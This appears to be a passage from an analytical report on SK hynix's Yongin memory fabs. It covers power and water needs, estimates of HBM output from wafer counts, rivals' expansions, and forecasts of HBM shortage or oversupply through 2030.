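The due dates for the power lines fit the plan to open the fourth fab's first cleanroom by 2033, but leave little room for delay. The table below gives a rough estimate of demand. It assumes that each of the four fabs has six cleanrooms with equal needs, that the cleanrooms open at the pace planned for Y1, and that the third and fourth fabs follow Y2 at intervals of 27 months.

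| End of year | Cleanrooms open | Power needed (GW) | Water needed (tonnes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9 | 2.3 | 230,000 |
| 2031 | 11 | 2.8 | 280,000 |
| 2032 | 13 | 3.3 | 340,000 |
| 2033 | 16 | 4.0 | 410,000 |

On these assumptions, SK hynix would need more than its first 3 GW of power around the middle of 2032. Power lines finished by the end of 2031 would be ready at least six months before then. Actual demand will probably rise more slowly, because SK hynix will fill each cleanroom with machines gradually.

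If the second-stage lines were delayed beyond 2033, the shortfall at the end of that year would be about 1 GW. The gas plant could just cover it if the plant is running by then and its output is additional to the first 3 GW.

Water could run short slightly earlier, in the second half of 2031, when demand would exceed the 265,000 tonnes a day from the first pipeline. By the end of 2033, SK hynix would need about 150,000 tonnes a day more than that pipeline supplies. The shortfall is nearly half of the first delivery planned from Paldang Dam, which Samsung's fabs will also need.

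## How much HBM the new fabs could add, and when

If every wafer were used for HBM, the first machines ordered for Y1 could supply about 525,000 stacks a month, roughly a tenth of what SK hynix probably makes today. Larger additions should follow between 2028 and 2030, when several forecasters expect memory to be easier to get.

### From wafers to accelerators

A fab's wafer count converts to HBM output as follows:

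stacks per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

Die yield is the share of dies that work, and stacking yield is the share of stacks that work after joining.

Two of the inputs for Y1 come from published reports. Wang gives 20,000 wafers a month for the first equipment, and SK hynix's current HBM4 has 12 DRAM dies per stack. SK hynix doesn't publish its yields or its dies per wafer, so the other inputs are assumptions: 500 dies per wafer, 70% die yield, 90% stacking yield and eight stacks per accelerator. A 12-inch wafer is about 70,700 square millimetres, so 500 dies per wafer allows about 140 square millimetres per die, including the waste at the edge.

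On these numbers, 20,000 wafers a month carry 10 million dies, of which 7 million work. Those make about 583,000 stacks, of which 525,000 work after stacking. That is enough for about 65,600 accelerators a month.

Revenue figures offer a rough check on the assumptions. About 30% of SK hynix's DRAM wafer capacity goes to HBM, according to Notebookcheck's *Don't read SK hynix's 54.3 trillion won fab plan*. Total capacity is about 550,000 wafers a month, so HBM gets 165,000, which the formula converts to 4.3 million stacks a month. Bernstein estimates SK hynix's third-quarter HBM revenue at $7.6 billion. TrendForce puts the average 2026 price at $1.67 per gigabit, according to Sean (2026), *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. If all the stacks were 12-high with 24-gigabit dies, that revenue would correspond to about 5.3 million stacks a month. The assumptions are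 therefore plausible and perhaps slightly low, though both the revenue estimate and the price are rough.

The table shows how the output of 20,000 wafers changes with yield and stack height. The last two rows assume that each added layer fails at the same rate as the layers in the base case.

| Case | Die yield | Dies per stack | Stacking yield | Stacks per month | Accelerators per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
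| Base case | 70% | 12 | 90% | 525,000 | 65,600 |
| Lower die yield | 60% | 12 | 90% | 450,000 | 56,300 |
| Higher die yield | 80% | 12 | 90% | 600,000 | 75,000 |
| Lower stacking yield | 70% | 12 | 80% | 467,000 | 58,300 |
| 16-high stacks | 70% | 16 | 87% | 380,000 | 47,500 |
| 8-high stacks | 70% | 8 | 93% | 816,000 | 102,000 |

Moving to 16-high stacks cuts the number of stacks by 28% but total memory by only about 3%. With 8-high stacks, the same wafers supply 55% more accelerators, each with a third less memory if capacity per die is unchanged.

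More HBM stacks may not immediately lead to more accelerators, because chip packagers must first join the stacks to processors. *Fab Tracker Q226*, an industry survey from August 2026, forecasts that a shortage of capacity for CoWoS, the main process for joining them, will last until 2028.

Y1's first production wafers are due in the fourth quarter of 2027, so its first stacks will probably reach customers in 2028. Extra packaging capacity in Cheongju should arrive sooner. SK hynix is discussing orders for more HBM4 bonding, cutting and inspection machines, according to equipment suppliers interviewed in *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026). The machines would probably go into P&T6, a converted older fab, and start work in the first half of 2027. At full operation, P&T6 could turn more than 20,000 additional wafers a month into HBM, as many as Y1's first machines can process.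 Those wafers would have to come from M15X or from lines that now make ordinary DRAM.

### The additions compared with present capacity

TrendForce noted in June 2026 that about 200,000 of SK hynix's current 550,000 wafers a month come from Wuxi, China. The reported additions in South Korea are large by comparison.

| Addition | Wafers per month | Share of present DRAM capacity | Reported timing | Stacks per month if all became HBM |
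|---|---|---|---|---|
| M15X | 80,000 | 15% | 2027 | 2.1 million |
| Y1, first equipment | 20,000 | 4% | First wafers late 2027 | 0.5 million |
| Y1, first cleanroom when full | 60,000 | 11% | No firm date | 1.6 million |
| Y1, all six cleanrooms | 360,000 | 65% | First half of 2030 | 9.5 million |

The three Y1 rows overlap, because each includes the one above it.

TweakTown's *SK Hynix plans to double wafer production capacity by 2030* credits Bloomberg with the same M15X numbers that a blog gave in the summer, and Bloomberg is the better source. The numbers fit SK hynix's plan to reach full capacity at M15X by the end of 2026 if "full capacity" refers only to the machines installed so far.

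The Korean trade publication The Elec reported that SK hynix would start Y1 at 60,000 wafers a month and add about as many every six months, according to Wccftech's *SK Hynix Was Already Planning To Double Memory Capacity*. That pace looks optimistic because the first equipment order covers only 20,000 wafers a month, and the company's own deadline for opening the sixth cleanroom is the end of 2030, after the fab is supposed to be running at full capacity.

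Morningstar analyst Jing Jie Yu similarly expects the first Yongin fab to raise SK hynix's total capacity by roughly 60% by 2030, according to the firm's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s record US IPO tests the AI trade’s hottest corner* (2026).

SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has set larger goals. On 2 June 2026 he said SK hynix aimed to double its wafer capacity within five years (Reuters, *SK Hynix plans to double wafer capacity in next five years*, 2026). In an interview with the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, he gave a goal of tripling capacity by 2034, which depends on finishing all four Yongin fabs (summarised in TrendForce, *SK hynix Advances DRAM and NAND Roadmap*, 2026).

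The Elec put the nearer target at roughly 1 million DRAM wafers a month by 2030. Present capacity of 550,000, plus 80,000 from M15X and 360,000 from Y1, comes to 990,000, so SK hynix would need to equip Y1 completely and keep nearly all its existing lines running.

Bank of America expects closures and upgrades of older fabs to offset much of the new capacity. It estimates that South Korea's memory wafer capacity will grow by less than 10% a year after these losses, according to Deep News' *SK hynix's 2028 Capacity Additions May Be Only One-Sixth of Original Plan*. Four years of 10% growth would raise capacity by 46%, far short of doubling it. The headline's one-sixth figure for SK hynix is harder to use because Deep News attributes it to the bank in one place and to industry insiders in another, and does not define the original plan.

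SK hynix can move wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM, so these figures are not forecasts of HBM output. If the company reaches 1 million wafers a month in 2030 and HBM's share stays at 30%, HBM wafers would rise from 165,000 to 300,000 a month, or 1.8 times the present number. Analysts cited by Notebookcheck expect the share to approach 40% by 2027. With the same total, a 40% share would bring HBM wafers to 2.4 times the present number, while a 20% share would increase them by only about a fifth.

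Profit will influence whether SK hynix uses wafers for HBM or ordinary DRAM. The company has settled its 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers, and its finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said the new terms would significantly narrow the profit gap between the two products (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). This should weaken the incentive to move wafers away from HBM, which arose when ordinary DRAM prices soared in 2026.

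### What Samsung, Micron and CXMT are adding

Samsung's largest comparable project is P5, a pair of fabs that could process about 600,000 wafers a month. BoreCraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, a blog post citing Korean newspapers, says mass production will start in late 2028 at the first fab and in 2029 or 2030 at the second. That capacity covers HBM, ordinary DRAM, NAND and chips made for other companies, so P5 may add less DRAM than Y1. Its first fab should also start about a year after Y1.

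Samsung is likely to add HBM before then by using existing fabs. It plans to begin mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and increase output in the second half, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. TrendForce notes that Samsung must also balance memory against its business of making processors for other companies, so moving lines may be harder for it than for SK hynix. Samsung has also announced an HBM plant for Onyang and Cheonan, but its *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026) gives no opening date or capacity for the plant and calls the whole plan, which runs to 2040, subject to change.

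Micron's next large fab, in Idaho, will open in 2027 at the earliest, according to BoreCraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*. Volume production there would therefore probably begin around the same time as at Y1. There is no reliable public figure for how much of the Idaho fab's output will be HBM.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, could increase HBM supply even without selling competitive HBM. If Chinese companies made more ordinary DRAM, prices for it would fall, which would give SK hynix, Samsung and Micron a reason to put more wafers into HBM. Morningstar's Yu expects expansion by memory makers, including Chinese companies, to ease the shortage over the next two years.

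### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Forecasters broadly agree that HBM will stay scarce in 2027. TrendForce expects the shortage to last through the year, and in September it forecast that the average HBM price would rise by 121%. According to *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026), TrendForce reasons that HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same advanced wafers, while new HBM generations take time to reach good yields. The move to more expensive HBM4 also raises the average. According to Sean, TrendForce made almost the same forecast in November, with the price rising from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, and identified stacking lines as a second bottleneck.

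Forecasts for 2028 differ. TrendForce expects memory prices in general to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell also expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity grows, but it predicts market growth through 2028 and a possible fall in 2029 as AI applications change (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*).

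MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, is more cautious about supply, giving 2028 as the earliest that all the makers' expansion plans could together add output (*The Memory Bottleneck Is Set To Persist Until 2028, Expert Says*, Benzinga, 2026). Samsung, citing several research firms, expects supply to remain tight in 2028. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026).

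Most of these forecasts cover memory as a whole, and HBM could become less scarce later than other memory. If ordinary DRAM prices fall in 2028 while HBM prices hold, makers will have good reason to switch lines to HBM, provided they have enough packaging capacity. That would ease the HBM shortage.

### The case for a lasting shortage

SK hynix bases its view mainly on AI spending. In June, Song reported a forecast that $3.379 trillion would be invested in AI data centres in 2030, which implies growth of about 49% a year from 2025. On the October earnings call, management expected the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to grow by 40% a year until 2030. It also expected cloud companies to raise capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, and their secured power capacity to more than double, according to 董.

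In the prospectus for its share sale, SK hynix warns that industry forecasts are "particularly likely to be inaccurate, especially over long periods of time", and says it does not know the assumptions behind those it cites.

Current orders are firmer evidence. SK hynix said customers were requesting more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and Samsung said customers kept asking for more after it had sold all its HBM for 2027. But buyers who fear a shortage may ask several makers for the same memory, so the requests probably overstate what they would buy.

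Physical limits on supply also support the makers' view. Samsung expects HBM4E and HBM5 dies to be larger than earlier ones and to need more wiring steps, so each wafer will yield fewer of them. Chey said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to double wafer production within five years, chief says* (2026) that a new memory fab takes at least three years to build. Projects approved in late 2026 could therefore add little supply before 2030.

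A more moderate forecast from the research firm Omdia weakens the argument for a shortage lasting that long. Omdia expects DRAM demand to grow by 19% a year through 2030, according to Edaily. At that rate demand would double between 2026 and 2030, while SK hynix plans to raise its DRAM wafer capacity by a factor of 1.8. If Omdia is counting bits, finer manufacturing processes could supply the remaining 10% or so by fitting more bits on each wafer, although a larger share of HBM would reduce the bits per wafer. SK hynix would thus roughly keep pace with demand, and the shortage would last only if rivals expanded more slowly or today's shortfall proved very large.

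### The case for oversupply

Long building times can also produce a glut, because makers approve fabs when prices are high and the output arrives years later, when demand may have fallen. Morningstar's Yu expects this to happen again, with new supply in 2027 and 2028 ending the makers' power over prices. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors had begun to worry about a glut by July 2026. In the last downturn, in 2023, SK hynix sold its products for less than they cost to make.

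Customers may also be unable to keep paying current prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that large cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If spending was 100 in 2025, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory would take 93 and then 202, so spending on everything else would fall from 105 to 95. Cloud companies cannot expand their data centres for long while spending less on everything except memory. They would have to increase their budgets faster, use less memory in each system or wait for prices to fall.

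Some chip designers are already trying to use less HBM. TrendForce expects accelerator designers to consider 8-high stacks before taller ones in 2027, even though 8-high stacks should cost 10–20% more per gigabyte because each base die serves less memory. According to TrendForce, Qualcomm is developing an alternative to HBM that stacks low-power DRAM directly on a logic die, and claims up to six times HBM's bandwidth per watt. Such a product would still need DRAM wafers, so it could reduce demand for SK hynix's HBM packaging plants more than for its fabs.

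Nvidia's change of chief executive in autumn 2026 added to doubts about AI spending. 권 reports that the industry still considers demand solid, partly because AMD and Broadcom could buy HBM that Nvidia did not need. Their purchases would help if Nvidia lost customers to them, but would do little if cloud companies cut their budgets for all accelerators.

### How far SK hynix can protect itself

정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈*, report that Kim responded to concern about oversupply on the October call by pointing to the plan to build fab shells early and equip them only as demand requires.

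This does protect most of the money. Notebookcheck puts the equipment for Y2 at up to 120 trillion won, more than three times the approved construction budget of 35.2 trillion. SK hynix can also afford to leave a building partly empty. The construction budgets for Y1 and Y2 total 66.2 trillion won, less than the company's operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The protection weakens once the company orders machines. Because delivery times are long, SK hynix must order much of its 2028 equipment in 2027, when HBM prices may be near their peak. It plans to raise capital spending substantially in 2027. If prices then fall, it can leave later cleanrooms empty, but it will already have paid for the machines in the earlier ones. Running those machines makes financial sense as long as sales cover materials, power and wages, so memory makers often keep producing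 during a glut.

SK hynix also cannot control its rivals' supply. If it holds back while Samsung and Micron expand, it could lose customers and still face lower prices. Switching production lines from HBM to ordinary DRAM would help only if the glut were confined to HBM.

SK hynix has covered part of the remaining risk by signing long-term contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years. Prices follow the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits to back their commitments, according to 권 and 박. The contracts should protect sales volumes better than profits, because prices can still fall within that range. The lower price limits and the size of the deposits are not public.

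SK hynix has signed contracts for more than 50% of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*. Its statement that DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out until 2029 also counts demand still under discussion. The company intends to keep a similar share under contract in later years, which could leave almost half of its output exposed to a fall in demand. The June 2026 announcement of its partnership with Nvidia gives no volumes or prices, so it is unclear whether the partnership reduces that exposure (NVIDIA, 2026).

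Samsung has signed contracts with 10 large customers, is negotiating with 10 more and wants to commit 60–70% of its 2030 capacity to such contracts. If AI spending weakened, customers who had signed with both Samsung and SK hynix might be committed to buying more than they needed and press both to renegotiate. Even without renegotiation, five-year contracts signed in 2026 would expire around 2031, two years before the fourth Yongin fab is due to open its first cleanroom.
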